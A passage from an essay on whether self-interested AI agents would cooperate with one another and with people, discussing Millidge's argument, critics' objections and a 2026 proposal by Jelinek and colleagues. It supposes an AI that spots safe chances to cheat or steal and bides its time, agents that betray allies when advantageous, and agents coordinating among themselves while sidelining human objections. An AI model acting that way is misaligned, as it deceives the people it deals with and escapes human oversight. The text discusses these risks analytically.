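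Millidge also thinks moral rules save people the effort of working out what would benefit them in each case. Suppose a thief gains 5 if he gets away with it and loses 20 if he is caught, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If he can't tell the safe opportunities from the risky ones, he loses 2.5 on average each time he steals (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20). He does best by never stealing, and a child who learns that stealing is wrong doesn't need to do the calculation. But an AI that could always spot the safe opportunities would take only those, and would gain an average of 3.5 per opportunity, including the ones it declined. Millidge recognizes this difficulty, and says that very capable systems might not need values in the human sense, because they could keep calculating the best moment to cheat, though that moment might never come.

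Competition could help with some of the other problems. If agents can choose their partners, an agent that has a permanent name and behaves transparently should attract more partners than one that keeps changing its identity. But selection works slowly, and many exchanges might go wrong before the untrustworthy agents disappeared. Millidge also points out that AI systems may be able to merge with each other, which would make it unclear which agent had earned a reputation or what was competing with what.

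Critics in the discussion that followed objected that this kind of cooperation need not include human beings. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Another distinguished real friendship from cooperation that lasts only while it is useful, arguing that a partner who cooperates only for that reason will betray its allies as soon as it sees an advantage. A third worried that people are easy to exploit because they tend to cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them.

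The objection about friendship matters more to the value of such a world than to its stability. People rely on shopkeepers every day without assuming the shopkeepers love them. An ally that cooperates out of self-interest can be quite predictable, as long as others can see what its interests are and notice when they change.

A greater worry is that people might be left out. In *The Post-Turing Condition*, Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents could come to settle among themselves what things mean. They argue that such agents could coordinate even if they represented the world differently, as long as each could interpret the others. To keep people involved, Jelinek and colleagues propose designing agents so that no shared interpretation counts as complete unless people can still dispute it. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments to support it and no technical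 method for building it. Competition might also discourage this design, because agents that had to wait for human objections would lose business to agents that didn't.

Very different minds can cooperate when each has something the other needs. Honeyguides, for example, lead honey-hunters to bees' nests, and the hunters leave wax for the birds. The hunters would have much less reason to do so if they could find the nests by themselves. Similarly, AI systems that could get everything they wanted from one another would have much less reason to cooperate with people, however well the two sides understood each other.
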